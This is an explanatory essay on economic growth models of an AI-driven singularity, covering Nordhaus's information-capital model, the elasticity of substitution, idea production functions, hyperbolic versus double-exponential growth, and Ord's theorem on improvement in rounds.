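# Could information capital produce ever faster growth? Economic models of an AI-driven singularity and the evidence so far

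## What is information capital, and how could it produce more of itself?

Information capital is the stock of chips, computers, software and data that businesses use to produce other things. As with other capital, somebody has to make it, and it lasts for a while. It includes data centres, trained AI models, and even a bank's file of past loans if the bank uses the file to decide on new ones.

Economists are especially interested in information capital because it might be able to do people's work. A second sewing machine is not much use to a tailor who is busy with one. If software and machinery could do the tailor's job too, a second set would produce as much as the first, and a third as much again. This could create a feedback loop in which AI systems raise output, firms spend part of the extra output on more chips and software, and the larger stock does more work, including improving chips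 and software. Growth could speed up, hold steady, or gradually stop, depending on how much each round adds to the next.

### Investment, research and data

The loop has three channels. The simplest is investment, which turns output into more machines. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review the theory in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, starting from the extreme case in which machines can do everything that workers do. If we ignore improvements in labour, output Y is then AK + L, where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers and A is the state of technology. Here, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. The number of machines compounds even if nobody improves them. If A also rises, the growth rate increases from year to year.

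*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the research channel in two steps. AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research. The larger workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. The chip industry already has a similar feedback loop, in which better chips run better chip-design tools, so such a loop alone is weak evidence of an intelligence explosion. The AI loop is new in how much of it might run without people. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues note in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly said they plan to use their models to develop the next ones.

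Businesses also produce data as they operate. A company that runs a warehouse, for example, ends up with records of how the work is done, and an AI developer can use them to automate more of it. Trammell and Korinek suggest that further large advances in AI may require gathering much of what people learn on the job. If so, data could limit growth as well as drive it, because even a vast number of virtual researchers would run short of data unless the wider economy kept generating it.

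These channels reinforce one another. In the model from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), higher output funds more research, and advances in one field raise productivity in others. Whether growth accelerates depends on the combined strength of these effects, so a research loop too weak to accelerate by itself might do so with investment behind it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds that "output" can mean a country's GDP or a single AI company's revenue. It argues that the loop is clearly already at work at the company level, since better models bring in money that buys chips and data. The paper also examines whether AI's contribution to research could keep progress accelerating without growth in staff or computing power. Its rough calculation puts current systems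 below that point but getting closer.

### Good, Simon and Nordhaus

The research channel goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that an explosion may not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

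Herbert Simon, a pioneering computer scientist and leading economist, came to a very different view in the same year. In *The Shape of Automation*, quoted by the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2017) in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Simon wrote that computers would be able to do anything a man can do "in our time", but he expected only a "continuing, but not greatly accelerated, rise in productivity". In a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, he mentioned average incomes of $14,000 in 1986, $28,000 in 2006 and $112,000 in 2046, which is a doubling every twenty years, or growth of about 3.5% a year.

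Nordhaus thinks the two halves probably can't both be true. Simon assumed that capital would keep receiving a roughly constant share of national income. Under that assumption, nearly all the gains from automation go to workers and growth doesn't keep accelerating. But if computers can replace people at everything, capital's share should rise, and the growth of capital then matters more and more to the growth of the economy.

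Nordhaus built a growth model around that possibility in a paper drafted in 2015 and published in 2021 in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*. In the model's extreme case, derived in the next section, the economy ends up as information capital producing information, which is "producing information ever faster every year". Unlike Good's explosion, Nordhaus's doesn't depend on machines making discoveries. His model assumes that the machines improve at a steady rate for reasons outside the model, and growth accelerates because information capital takes over from labour in production.

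### The parts of a growth model

A production function is a rule that gives output for any combination of inputs. Nordhaus uses Y = F(AK, L), where Y is output, K is capital, L is labor and A is the level of technology. Because A multiplies K, technical progress is *capital-augmenting*, which means that doubling A has the same effect on output as doubling the number of machines. A grows at a yearly rate of h.

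Capital accumulates because people save. If they save a fraction s of output Y, and a fraction δ of the capital stock K wears out or becomes obsolete each year (depreciation), the stock changes by sY − δK.

A hypothetical economy shows why replacing workers matters so much. Suppose output is 100, capital is 300, people save and invest 20% of output, and 5% of the capital wears out each year. Investment is 20 and depreciation is 15, so capital grows by 5. Suppose also that labour and technology stay constant, and that 1% more capital yields a third of a per cent more output. Each addition to capital then adds less output than the one before, while depreciation rises in proportion to capital. Growth stops when output reaches about 115, because investment is then only enough to replace the capital that wears out.

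In the next case, machines do all the work, and output stays at a third of the capital stock however large the stock gets. With the same saving rate, capital and output now grow by 1.7% a year indefinitely. If each machine becomes twice as productive, they grow by 8.3% a year. In the economy that needs workers, the same improvement would have raised output once, and growth would then have stopped again. Here it permanently raises the growth rate, so steady improvement in machines makes growth ever faster.

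The "third of a per cent" in that example is the exponent α. In a competitive economy it equals the *capital share*, meaning the part of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers, and a third is a common round figure for it today. It also provides the basic sum of growth accounting:

growth of Y = α × (h + growth of K) + (1 − α) × growth of L

*Total factor productivity* (TFP) is the part of output that measured capital and labour do not explain. If engineers make every machine 3% more productive while the measured quantities of machines and labour stay the same, output rises by 1% and statisticians record 1% TFP growth. If statisticians instead adjust the capital stock for quality, as American agencies do with computers, the improvement counts as more capital in the industries that use computers and as TFP growth in the industry that makes them.

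### The elasticity of substitution

Whether α stays at a third depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between capital and labour, σ. This is the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of machines to workers when machine services become 1% cheaper relative to labour. Firms nearly always use more of something when it gets cheaper, but they don't always use enough more to raise their total spending on it.

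Take a firm that spends $100 on machine services for every $100 of wages, and let machine services become 10% cheaper relative to labour.

| σ between capital and labour | Machine services per hour of labour | Spending on them per $100 of wages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 5.4% | $94.87 |
| 1 | up 11.1% | $100.00 |
| 1.25 | up 14.1% | $102.67 |

When the price of capital falls and σ is 0.5, the firm buys more capital but spends less on it. If σ is 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, the rise in quantity exactly offsets the fall in price, so the capital share stays constant. If σ is 1.25, spending on capital rises.

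The three figures differ little after one price cut, but after ten cuts of the same size they are about $59, $100 and $130. If prices keep falling, the capital share approaches zero in the top row and 100% in the bottom row, so a small disagreement about σ leads to opposite predictions for the long run. Trammell and Korinek interpret the evidence as putting σ between capital and labour at no more than 1 today, and ask whether AI will raise it. Models that split production into separate tasks use a different σ, which measures substitution between tasks and can be low even where a machine perfectly replaces a worker within a task.

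### How research effort becomes technology

So far A has improved for no stated reason. To bring in the research channel, economists add an *idea production function*, which in its standard form is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R^λ

Here dA/dt is the rate at which technology improves and R is research effort. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of technology, R^λ × A^(−β).

The exponent λ describes how crowding affects research. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but if it is 0.5, they make progress only 41% faster because they duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results. In *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Epoch AI reasonably questions treating λ as constant. A constant λ implies that every doubling of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion, however many there already are,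 but nobody has seen research run on the scale that automation might allow.

The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. If β is 1, doubling the level of technology halves the growth rate that the same research effort produces, while if β is zero, past discoveries don't affect that rate.

The ratio r = λ/β is the *return to research*, the percentage by which technology eventually rises after a sustained 1% rise in research effort. This is because technology grows steadily only if rising effort exactly offsets rising difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of R must equal β times the growth rate of A. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about a third for the American economy. At that value, research effort has to grow by 3% a year to keep technology growing by 1%.

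Data on past research give a much more precise estimate of r than of λ and β separately, and this matters if AI raises research effort suddenly. Suppose technology is growing by 1% a year and effort doubles overnight. With λ = 1 and β = 3, growth immediately doubles to 2% a year, then falls back towards 1%. With λ = 0.1 and β = 0.3, it rises only to 1.07% and falls back very slowly. In both cases r is a third and technology ends up 26% above its old path. But half of that gain arrives within two decades with the larger exponents, and takes more than two centuries with the smaller ones.

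All this treats research effort as something that arrives from outside. Once AI systems do the research, better technology *is* more research effort, and the value r = 1 becomes a dividing line. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the logic in terms of doublings. Above one, doubling research effort more than doubles the supply of automated research, which more than pays for the next doubling, so progress accelerates. Below one, each round buys less than the next round costs. In its pure form this assumes that people are no longer needed anywhere in the research. (Some models of this kind even reach infinite output on a finite date, which is usually a sign that the model has stopped applying.)

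### Fast computers in a slow economy

Computing has already improved much faster than the economy as a whole has grown. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. He argues that there was no reason for the whole economy to keep pace, because production also needs labour, energy and materials, and people need food as well as "electronic output".

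In growth accounting, an industry adds to overall growth roughly its own growth multiplied by its share of spending. Computers made up about 2% of American consumption in 2000, and their price was falling by about 10% a year relative to other goods. Multiplying these gives a contribution of about 0.2 percentage points a year, which is helpful but far from explosive growth.

Computers' share of spending can grow if σ is high enough. Nordhaus works through an example with σ at 1.25, this time between computers and other consumer goods. The share rises from 2.0% to 2.6% over a decade, close to what actually happened, and total consumption growth rises from 1.20% to 1.26% a year. At that pace, computers would take about 156 years to reach half of all spending. With σ at 0.5, their share would instead shrink to about 1.2% after ten years, and further progress in computing would matter less and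 less.

However much of their budget consumers move into computing, total consumption can grow no faster than the computing sector, so consumption growth is limited to 10% in Nordhaus's example. This limit disappears only when information capital replaces other inputs in *production*, because part of the extra output can then go into making more information capital.

A small share of spending is weaker evidence about the research channel, because a little computing power can do a lot of research. Trammell and Korinek put American spending on information-processing equipment in 2024 at less than 2% of GDP, which they take as a sign of how much room there is to expand. They estimate that if AI software matched the brain in ability and efficiency, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world.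 That capacity had been doubling about every ten months.

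## How does Nordhaus's model turn cheaper information into accelerating growth?

Nordhaus applies the production function from the previous section to information capital K and puts every other input into L, which he thinks of mainly as labour. L grows at a constant rate n, and s and h are constant too. If we ignore depreciation, which makes little difference to the argument, the model is two lines long:

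Y = F(AK, L)

dK/dt = sY

Dividing the second line by K gives the growth rate of capital, sY/K. Putting that into the growth-accounting sum from the previous section gives

growth of Y = α × (h + sY/K) + (1 − α) × n

Since s, h and n are constants, growth can change only if α or Y/K changes. If σ between capital and labour is also constant, the ratio of capital's share of income to labour's share grows at

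(1 − 1/σ) × (growth of AK − growth of L)

AK grows faster than L in this model because A by itself grows at the rapid rate h. So whether α rises or falls depends only on whether σ is above or below one.

### Below one, at one and above one

If σ is below one, α falls towards zero and the growth formula reduces to n, so output per worker stops growing however good the machines get. For example, if σ is 0.5, the number of workers is fixed, and capital's share starts at a third, even infinitely productive machines would raise output by only 50%, because there would be too few workers to use with them.

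If σ is exactly one, α is constant and Y/K settles at a constant level. When Y/K is high, capital grows faster than output, which lowers the ratio, and when it is low the reverse happens. Capital and output eventually grow at the same rate, n + αh/(1 − α). With α at a third, h at 10% and constant labour, the economy then grows by 5% a year indefinitely.

If σ is above one, α rises towards 100% and the labour term drops out. Production becomes approximately Y = cAK, where c is a constant, so Y/K equals cA and rises at rate h. Growth tends to

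growth of Y = h + sY/K

The h term reflects yearly improvements in existing machines. The sY/K term reflects the machines people add, and the same saving rate raises output by a larger percentage each year. An economy that has already reached this stage, with s at 20%, Y/K at a third and h at 10%, grows by 16.7% a year, of which 6.7 percentage points come from new machines. That contribution doubles about every seven years, so growth is about 23% after seven years and 37% after fourteen.

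The growth rate in Nordhaus's model rises without limit, but only exponentially, so output is finite on every date. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) notes that Nordhaus's tests don't distinguish this path from one where output becomes infinite on a finite date.

### The simulation

Nordhaus found the result so surprising that he ran a simulation to check that it was neither a mistake nor "a possibility for distant millennia". He held labour constant, let capital's productivity improve by 10% a year, and set σ at 1.25. In the January 2017 revision of the paper, simulated growth passes 200% a year, the top of the chart's scale, after about 70 years.

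The 2017 revision doesn't give the saving rate or the starting capital share, and the dates depend on both. The table below shows a similar calculation without depreciation. Capital's share starts at a third, and capital initially grows by 5% a year, a pace it would keep forever if σ were one. The growth rates are instantaneous and continuously compounded.

| Year | Capital's share of income | Growth of output | Growth of wages |
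|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| 25 | 52% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| 50 | 74% | 17.6% | 14% |
| 70 | 91% | 42% | 33% |

With these starting values, growth passes 20% a year, Nordhaus's threshold for an economic singularity, around year 54, when capital's share is 77%. In his simulation, growth crosses that threshold when capital's share is about 80%, so the two paths have much the same shape. Growth here passes 200% a year around year 90, somewhat later than in his version.

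The acceleration takes decades, even though machines improve by 10% every year from the start, because capital can produce little without workers until machines are much better and more numerous. When σ is above one, capital can produce something with no workers at all, but if everyone in the table's economy stopped working on the first day, output would fall to 1/243 of its previous level, or about 0.4%. With σ at 1.1, the fraction would be about 1/177,000, and the acceleration would take far longer.

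This output without workers is also the model's most demanding assumption. *Nonlinear Domar aggregation over transforming production networks* (2024), which models a singularity in the links between industries, also requires that some finite amount of other inputs can replace labour completely. Under the usual constant-σ formula, this holds whenever σ exceeds one. An economist who uses that formula to estimate σ at 1.25 from small changes in the number of machines per worker is therefore also assuming how much an economy with almost no workers could produce, without having observed one.

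### Why wages soar while labour's share vanishes

In Nordhaus's simulation, wage growth keeps accelerating and reaches 200% a year in year 80. Wages rise even as machines take over because machines and workers are still imperfect substitutes when σ is 1.25, so each worker becomes more valuable as machines become more abundant.

If the number of workers is constant and employers pay them what an extra worker would add to output, wages grow at 1/σ times the growth rate of output. With σ at 1.25, wages grow 80% as fast as output, as the table shows. In a year when wages triple, output nearly quadruples, so workers become much richer but their share of income falls by about a quarter. Nordhaus compares their income to enormous crumbs from a fast-growing mountain of cake.

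The same formula shows that wages do this well only because σ is just above one. If σ were 5, wages would grow a fifth as fast as output. If machines were perfect substitutes for workers, as in the AK + L economy of the previous section, wages wouldn't rise at all. Trammell and Korinek conclude more generally that wages may rise or fall under full automation, depending on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and the direction of technical change.

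Nordhaus also considers a case in which information capital is a perfect substitute for unskilled workers but an imperfect one for skilled workers. The unskilled wage then falls along with the price of capital, while the skilled wage rises rapidly. He gives the example of "lightning calculators", people who could add up several columns of figures at once and were paid a premium until calculating machines arrived. Computers could instead replace doctors and professors first. Skilled people would then move into unskilled jobs, and Nordhaus expects much less inequality among workers in that case.

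Almost all income eventually goes to the owners of capital, an outcome Nordhaus calls "the euthanasia of the laboring classes". The effect on ordinary people would depend on who owns the companies and what governments tax. Nordhaus also writes that the return on capital would fall to zero, which appears to be a mistake. In his equations, a unit of capital earns αY/K, and Y/K rises at rate h, so the return rises without limit.

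### When consumers do the substituting

Consumers, like firms, can switch towards things that are getting cheaper. The economist William Baumol pointed out that productivity grows slowly in some industries, such as live music, where a concert needs about as many musicians as it always has. Prices in these industries rise relative to prices elsewhere. If people keep buying their products anyway, these industries take up a growing share of total spending and slow overall growth, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease.

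Nordhaus asks whether the disease could run in reverse. His demand-side model has two goods, information and handicrafts, which firms make from the same input. Productivity rises quickly in information and slowly in handicrafts, and total consumption grows at the average of the two rates, weighted by each good's share of spending. The ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts grows at (σ − 1) times the gap between the two rates, where σ now measures substitution between the goods.

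If σ is above one, spending moves towards information and growth rises towards the faster of the two rates. As in the previous section's computer example, growth can't exceed that rate, because making more information doesn't increase the shared input.

Nordhaus tested the demand side using US data on 89 categories of consumer spending, from owner-occupied housing to food eaten on farms, with records starting in 1929. For each category, he compared the change in its share of spending with the change in its relative price. If demand is elastic, categories that become relatively cheaper should gain share.

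From 1929 to 2012, a category whose relative price fell by 10% typically lost about 4.5% of its share, which implies a σ between goods of roughly 0.56. A regression that pools several shorter periods gives a weaker effect and a σ of about 0.8. In the latest period, 1990 to 2013, the relationship reverses and σ is about 1.17, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from one.

The long-period regression includes only 48 categories, presumably because the others have no records going back to 1929, and the missing categories probably include many of the newest products. Rising incomes could also bias the result. If people buy more health care because they are richer, and its price happens to be rising too, the extra spending will look like inelastic demand in the regression. Nordhaus assumes that such income effects are unrelated to price changes.

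As a group, the information-technology categories gained share of spending while their prices fell, but not every category did. Between 1990 and 2012, the price of information equipment fell by an average of 21% a year and its share of spending rose by 4.7% a year. Video equipment lost share even though its price fell by 11% a year.

Nordhaus estimates that, across all consumption, these shifts in what Americans buy have slowed growth by about 0.1% a year. That is too small to matter much for the singularity question, and even a large positive effect would have been limited by the ceiling described above.

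### What the model takes as given

Technical progress comes from outside the model, so h stays the same however much the economy spends on computing. But growth keeps accelerating only while h stays positive. If engineers ran out of improvements in year 50 of the table, growth would drop at once from 17.6% to about 10%, then fall gradually towards 3% a year, even with nearly all income going to capital.

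The assumption could also understate the acceleration, because h itself would rise if a richer economy produced better machines. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), production generates the data that allow more automation, and output becomes infinite in finite time.

 

L includes office buildings, lorries and power stations as well as people. By Nordhaus's figures, information-processing equipment and intellectual property such as software and research made up only about a tenth of American private capital in 2012. Capital earns about a third of national income, so if information capital earned a tenth of that, its share would start at about 3%. With σ at 1.25 and progress at 10% a year, that share would take roughly another century to reach 33%, where the table begins.

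But people can build more lorries and power stations, and a fast-growing economy presumably would. One commenter in the forum discussion *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* doubts that information capital would reach the very high share it does in the model, and that physical capital would keep growing so slowly. If machines can also build and run the physical equipment, L is a looser constraint than the model assumes. Land and raw materials are harder to expand, and the model can't separate them from the rest of L.

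The model also leaves out every improvement in L. Growth per person therefore falls to zero when σ is below one, which is too pessimistic if workers' skills, medicines and management keep getting better. In that case, growth would more plausibly fall back to whatever pace those improvements can sustain.

The model treats σ as constant, but Nordhaus's own estimates for American business are 0.93 for 1948 to 1965 and 1.19 for 1965 to 2014. These assume that technical progress has favoured neither capital nor labour. When he allows for a steady bias, the estimates fall to 0.48 and 0.83. It is hard to tell from the data which version is right, because a rising capital share could mean either that firms readily substitute capital for labour or that new technology favours capital.

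A σ above one today also doesn't guarantee a σ above one later. Firms may automate the easy jobs first and find the rest much harder to automate. If some essential tasks still need people, σ could fall as machines become abundant, and growth would slow again. AI could also push σ up. Nordhaus argues that earlier inventions multiplied human work, whereas a superintelligent machine would replace the intelligence behind it. He points out that cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, while cutting it from one to none makes output per pilot infinite.

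### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson responded to the 2015 draft in a post called *Failed Singularity Model*. He notes that growth accelerates in the model "even though the rate of innovation never changes". He also points out that the data contradict four of Nordhaus's six empirical predictions, and that the best estimates put σ between capital and labour below one. Hanson praises the paper for setting a good standard, but says many other economic models of a singularity are possible and asks whether anyone can find a simple one that fits the data better.

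The model's logic holds even with a constant rate of innovation, since growth will accelerate in any model where a steadily improving input replaces one that isn't improving. But because the rate is constant, we can learn little from the model about Good's intelligence explosion.

Hanson's claim about the data is better supported, though "below one" is a stronger conclusion than Nordhaus's own. In the 2017 revision, Nordhaus puts σ close to one and writes that on this question "the data speak softly if at all".

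A defender of the model could also reply, fairly, that the failed predictions show only that the economy wasn't on the accelerating path when Nordhaus looked, not what would happen if AI later raised σ. But if σ can change whenever a new technology arrives, we can't use past data to predict when the acceleration will start. We can't use the model either, because it has no equation for σ.

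## What must a model contain for output to become infinite on a finite date?

In Nordhaus's model, the growth rate rises over time because machines improve by h every year, whatever happens in the economy. A model can produce infinite output on a finite date, without assuming it, only if the growth rate rises with the *level* of something that growth itself produces, such as capital, technology or, for most of human history, people. A larger stock then grows faster, so each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings can fit into a finite number of years.

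### One equation, three kinds of growth

The simplest equation with this feature is

dy/dt = c × y^(1+e)

Here y could be output, technology or population, and c is a positive constant. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, c × y^e. The exponent e measures the strength of the feedback. If e is 1, doubling y doubles its growth rate, and if e is 0.5, doubling y raises its growth rate by 41%.

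If e is zero, the growth rate never changes and y grows exponentially, doubling about every 35 years at 2% a year. If e is negative, growth slows as y gets bigger, but it never stops. For example, if e is −0.5 and growth starts at 2% a year, y quadruples in a century, and by then growth has halved to 1%.

If e is positive, it is easiest to follow y^(−e), which shrinks as y grows. Under this equation it falls by the same amount, e × c, every year. Anything that falls by a fixed amount each year eventually reaches zero, and when y^(−e) is zero, y is infinite. The wait is

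time to infinity = 1 / (e × today's growth rate)

If an economy is growing at 2% a year today and e equals 1, its output becomes infinite in 1/(1 × 0.02) = 50 years. The table compares this economy with one that keeps growing at 2%. Both start with an output of 1, and the growth rates are instantaneous.

| Year | Growth rate if e = 1 | Output if e = 1 | Output at a steady 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1 | 1 |
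| 25 | 4% | 2 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 10% | 5 | 2.2 |
| 45 | 20% | 10 | 2.5 |
| 49 | 100% | 50 | 2.7 |
| 50 | infinite | infinite | 2.7 |

Growth passes Nordhaus's 20% threshold only in the last five years before output becomes infinite. Halfway to that date, output is only about a fifth higher than it would have been with steady growth. National accounts could therefore look fairly ordinary for decades in an economy on a hyperbolic path.

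The date is also very sensitive to e. If growth is 2% today, output becomes infinite in 100 years if e is 0.5 and in 500 years if e is 0.1. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of the equation in which improvements arrive at random times. It proves that if e could lie anywhere near zero, the average wait is infinite, even if we know that e is positive and an explosion is therefore certain. This is because the formula for the wait contains 1/e, which grows without limit as e approaches zero. Forecasting a date for the singularity therefore requires a fairly precise estimate of e.

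### Steady outside progress stops short of infinity

In the limiting case of Nordhaus's model, where capital does all the work, the output-capital ratio starts at some value c and rises at rate h. Capital then grows at the rate s × c × exp(ht), where s is the saving rate and exp is the exponential function. Adding up that growth over time gives

K = K0 × exp[(sc/h) × (exp(ht) − 1)]

This is double-exponential growth, an exponential inside another exponential. However large t is, the right-hand side is a finite number.

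Capital can still become extremely large while remaining finite. With s at 20%, c at a third and h at 10%, as in the previous section's example, it initially grows by 6.7% a year. It reaches about 10 times its starting level after 15 years, about 336,000 times after 30, and a multiple with 43 digits after 50. A hyperbolic economy with the same initial growth and e equal to 1 would reach infinity in year 15. Neither path should be taken literally for long. They are hard to tell apart for the first ten years, when capital roughly triples on both, and separate only as the hyperbolic one nears its final date.

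Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two types of singularity. In a "Type I" growth explosion, growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at every moment. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. Nordhaus's model produces the first type, as does their own example of an economy in which machines perform every task in making goods while technology improves steadily. They interpret the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge as expecting a Type II event, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil's date of around 2045 as the start of a Type I explosion.

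### Letting capital do the research

To turn the first type into the second, let technology depend on capital. Suppose machines do all the work in production, and also contribute to research with an exponent x:

dK/dt = s × A × K

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × K^x

As before, β measures how much harder ideas become to find. In the first equation, capital grows at rate sA, and in the second, technology grows at rate A^(−β) × K^x.

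Technology can't stay out of step with capital for long. If A is high for the amount of capital, capital grows quickly while research progress is slow, and the reverse happens if A is low. The two settle into a relationship in which A is proportional to some power of K, which we can call K^p. Technology must then grow p times as fast as capital, so A^(−β) × K^x has to equal p × s × A. That means A^(1+β) is proportional to K^x, and therefore

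A is proportional to K^(x/(1+β))

Since capital grows at rate sA, its growth rate also rises in proportion to K^(x/(1+β)). This is the equation we started with, with e = x/(1+β). Because e is positive whenever x is positive, capital grows hyperbolically no matter how small its role in research is or how quickly ideas get harder to find. Trammell and Korinek reach the same conclusion.

Capital in this economy compounds even without technological progress, so growth accelerates if research makes the machines even slightly better as they become more numerous.

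A small x can delay the date by centuries. If capital grows by 6.7% a year today and β is 3, output becomes infinite in 60 years when x is 1 (so e is 0.25), but in 600 years when x is 0.1. The result that growth is hyperbolic for any positive x describes only where the equations eventually lead, so an economist who cares about this century also needs to know the values of x and β.

The requirement is much stricter if production still needs people. With a constant number of workers, output and capital then grow only as fast as technology. If machines do all the research, technology therefore grows at a rate proportional to A^(λ−β), so e is λ − β, which is positive only if the return to research r is above one.

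Between these extremes, machines could do some of the work in both places. Aghion and colleagues consider an economy in which output is proportional to A × K^α, with a constant number of workers and researchers, and technology again grows at rate A^(−β) × K^x. They interpret α and x as the fractions of tasks that machines perform in production and in research. Output becomes infinite in finite time if

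x / (1 − α) > β

Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, explains this intuitively using "loop gain". A lasting 1% improvement in technology raises output and therefore investment, which leaves capital 1/(1−α) per cent higher. A lasting 1% rise in capital then improves technology by x/β per cent. The loop gain is the product of these two effects, and growth explodes if it exceeds one. If α, x and β are all 0.5, the gain is 2, so a 1% improvement in technology produces a 2% improvement after one trip around the loop.

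If β is 3 instead, and machines do the same fraction of tasks in production as in research, an explosion requires them to do more than three quarters of the tasks in each. So an explosion doesn't strictly require full automation, but this depends on σ between tasks being exactly one. If σ is below one, as Aghion and colleagues think more natural, the tasks that still need people limit growth, and an explosion requires machines to do every task.

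The condition holds, although the original chapter's proof of it contained a mistake. Philip Trammell found the mistake and supplied a correct proof. In December 2025, Jones gave the problem to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and published its shorter proof because he found it so elegant. This proof rescales capital and technology so that neither has diminishing returns in its own equation. It then shows that the rescaled technology grows at least as fast as y in an equation of the form dy/dt = c × y^(1+e), where e is positive exactly when the loop gain exceeds one. Depreciation doesn't change the condition, because it grows only in proportion to capital and the feedback eventually exceeds it.

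The cases so far are as follows, with the number of people constant.

| What machines do | How output grows |
|---|---|
| All production, with technology improving at a steady outside rate | Double-exponentially |
| All research, but production needs people | Hyperbolically if r > 1 |
| Part of production and part of research, with σ between tasks at one | Hyperbolically if x/(1−α) > β |
| All production and any part of research | Hyperbolically for any x > 0 |

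### Infinitely many rounds in a finite time

This kind of explosion requires a growth rate that rises with the level of y, but the rate may rise too slowly. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example dA/dt = A × log(A). Here the growth rate goes up by a fixed number of percentage points with each doubling of A, so later doublings take roughly 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of the time an early one took. The sum of these fractions has no limit, so A stays finite at every date. By contrast, the doublings in the hyperbolic example above take 25 years, then 12.5, then 6.25 and so on, for a total of 50 years.

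Ord thinks the A × log(A) case could plausibly arise if, for example, each AI researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers. Kurzweil preferred this equation for AI progress because it doesn't reach infinity on a finite date.

A bigger problem for the hyperbolic models is that their feedback is instantaneous. In their equations, an improvement speeds up research the moment it is made. Real improvements come in rounds, because a person or an AI system has to design a better model or chip, make it, and put it to work before it can contribute to the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time*.

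His theorem, published in August 2026, says that a quantity that improves in rounds becomes infinite on a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds happen before that date.
- The improvements add up to infinity.

Both conditions are necessary because finitely many finite improvements always give a finite result, and infinitely many may too. If the nth round takes 1/n years, A stays finite on every date, even if each round multiplies it by 2^A. But A becomes infinite on a finite date if the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, even if each round adds only 1/n to it.

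In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both conditions. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. If this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings take a total of four years.

If rounds have a minimum length, however short, the theorem rules out reaching infinity on a finite date. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a fixed delay between making an improvement and using it. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the length of a round can approach zero. He says some rounds take seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the software around itself, but these cover only a small part of what makes AI better. By his account, designing a better training process takes months, and developing a successor to the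 most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades.

If the economy in the 50-year example compounds only once a year, each year's output is last year's output y plus 0.02 × y². In year 50, when the original version reaches infinity, output is 18 times its starting level and growing 36% a year. By year 60, output is still finite, but it is a 37-digit multiple of its starting level.

The delay keeps output finite, but it postpones the absurd results by less than a decade. Ord's theorem is therefore a good reason to doubt a literal singularity, but not to expect slow growth. Ord similarly notes that if AI made research ten times faster and the curve otherwise kept its shape, every year would still bring a decade of progress.

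The theorem also makes an explosion harder to recognise from data. If some measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and its growth rate kept rising by ten points a month, it would never become infinite on a finite date. Yet many economists would fit those first three months with a hyperbola, which does. Whether a process ends in a singularity depends on how it behaves at every higher level, which nobody can observe in advance.

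### Why most authors don't believe the infinity

Ord writes that he isn't sure anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The usual view is that the equation describes some stretch of history well and then stops applying. Exponential models have the same limitation. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially only until food runs short, but biologists still find the exponential useful. A hyperbola might similarly describe AI progress across many orders of magnitude before that progress reaches some limit.

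In his sketch of how that could happen, research by people first produces steady exponential growth. As AI systems take over the work, rounds get shorter and growth accelerates. Once rounds can get no shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and it finally levels off as the systems approach a ceiling. On this view, the hyperbola would fit only the second phase. The date on which the equation reaches infinity is still informative, because its assumptions must fail before then.

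Economic incentives could also keep growth from exploding. Aghion and colleagues describe a model in which every innovation has one step that machines can do and another that needs human researchers. A firm profits from an innovation only until the next one displaces it. If machines make innovations arrive in very quick succession, firms no longer find the human step worth paying for, and growth tapers off. Automating both steps wouldn't necessarily remove the limit. Trammell and Korinek note that growth doesn't explode even in the many models of this kind that treat capital as the only input to research, because firms invest in an innovation only if it will stay ahead long enough to repay its cost.

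Some measures, though, could reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake, which becomes infinite when the system's reliability at a set of tasks reaches 100%. He warns that a popular measure of AI progress, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, has much the same property. An infinite value on a test of office tasks wouldn't imply unlimited intelligence.

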